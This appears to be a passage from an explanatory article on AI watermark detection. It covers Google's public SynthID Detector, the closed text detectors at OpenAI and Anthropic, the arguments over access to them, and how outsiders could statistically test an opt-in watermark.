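*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone detection platform on October 7. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), citing TechCrunch, says the platform opened on October 6. Anyone who signs in can upload a file in one of 20 image, video and audio formats. Google limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk checking. It deletes each file after the check but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours.

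The detector returns either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry the mark. It recognises marks in media from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text for longer than Anthropic or OpenAI have marked theirs, but a teacher with a suspicious essay can't use Google's detector. *Statistical Watermarking for LLM Output* (tianpan.co, 2026) notes that Google has released the SynthID-Text code. Developers can use it to mark text with their own keys, but checking text for Gemini's watermark requires Google's key.

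OpenAI also has a public checker for SynthID marks on its own images and audio, so people can now check an OpenAI image through either OpenAI or Google. OpenAI does not say in its account of the partnership who holds the keys. Google may be able to test for its partners' marks itself, or its portal may forward the file to the partner.

If Google runs the test itself, someone who suspects OpenAI of falsely denying that an image carries its watermark can compare the two companies' answers. Google provides the second detector that the pharmacist in the earlier example lacked, though both companies rely on Google's technology and could share its errors. If the portal instead forwards the file to OpenAI, both answers come from OpenAI. For text, there is no second public detector of either kind.

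### Reasons for keeping text detectors closed

OpenAI's main reason is "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", as quoted by Rijo. In 2024, OpenAI also warned that a text watermark could be easy for bad actors to get around and could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid, as quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*. The company also had commercial reasons for caution. van der Watt's *OpenAI hesitant to release accurate ChatGPT text detector* reports that people in a global survey supported a detection tool by four to one, but nearly a third of ChatGPT users in an internal survey said one would put them off.

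Anthropic presents its preview as a way of meeting its commitments under the Code and gives no separate reason for excluding everyone else.

The risk of errors is a good reason to treat text differently from images. Rijo cites a Google DeepMind test in which a version of SynthID for partners' images was detected 99.72% of the time under the worst alterations tried, at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Those are Google's own figures and do not describe the public portal. Still, OpenAI's text detector finds only 17% of passages with a quarter of the words replaced, even at a false positive rate of 1 in 100. The risk of forgery is a weaker reason to restrict access, since Milis and colleagues found that a yes-or-no detector adds little to it.

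ArentFox Schiff objects that nobody can independently confirm a result, and that writers cannot see whether their own text carries a mark, which puts them at a disadvantage. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that a communications team that uses Claude only to tidy or translate a press release could send out marked text. A newspaper receiving the release may qualify for Anthropic's preview, while the team that wrote it probably does not. Similarly, a university may qualify while its students probably do not. Anthropic already lets some businesses check their own output, and it could reduce this imbalance by offering individual customers a limited number of yes-or-no checks.

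*Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (Ziv, 2026) makes a different criticism: watermarks and detectors may create false confidence in content that appears genuine. Closing the detectors to the public does not solve this problem, because a journalist with approved access can also mistake "no watermark found" for proof that a person wrote the text.

### What an outsider can confirm without the provider's help

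Outsiders cannot test a passage for a watermark from Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT without the provider's key or detector. They can still check a file's signed metadata, look for hidden characters in text and study the published methods.

Given textGrain's design, OpenAI's API customers could use the opt-in to measure the watermark's effect. A customer could ask a model to complete "The weather today is very" 1,000 times with the watermark off and 1,000 times with it on. In Li's example, "warm" would appear about 500 times without the watermark and either 700 or 300 times with it. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 21, so chance would almost never produce a gap of 200.

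A gap like that would be good evidence that the switch works. It would not reveal the key or show that ChatGPT's text is watermarked. The experiment would fail if OpenAI chose a new key at random for each request. Anthropic's help page describes no such switch for Claude. An outsider could instead compare an older Claude model's current answers with answers saved before Anthropic added the watermark to it, as long as nothing else about the model had changed.

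The opt-in also gives API customers the marked and unmarked samples that TTP-Detect needs. However, the TTP-Detect paper does not test the method on textGrain, and in its tests with SynthID-Text the method often flagged unmarked text.
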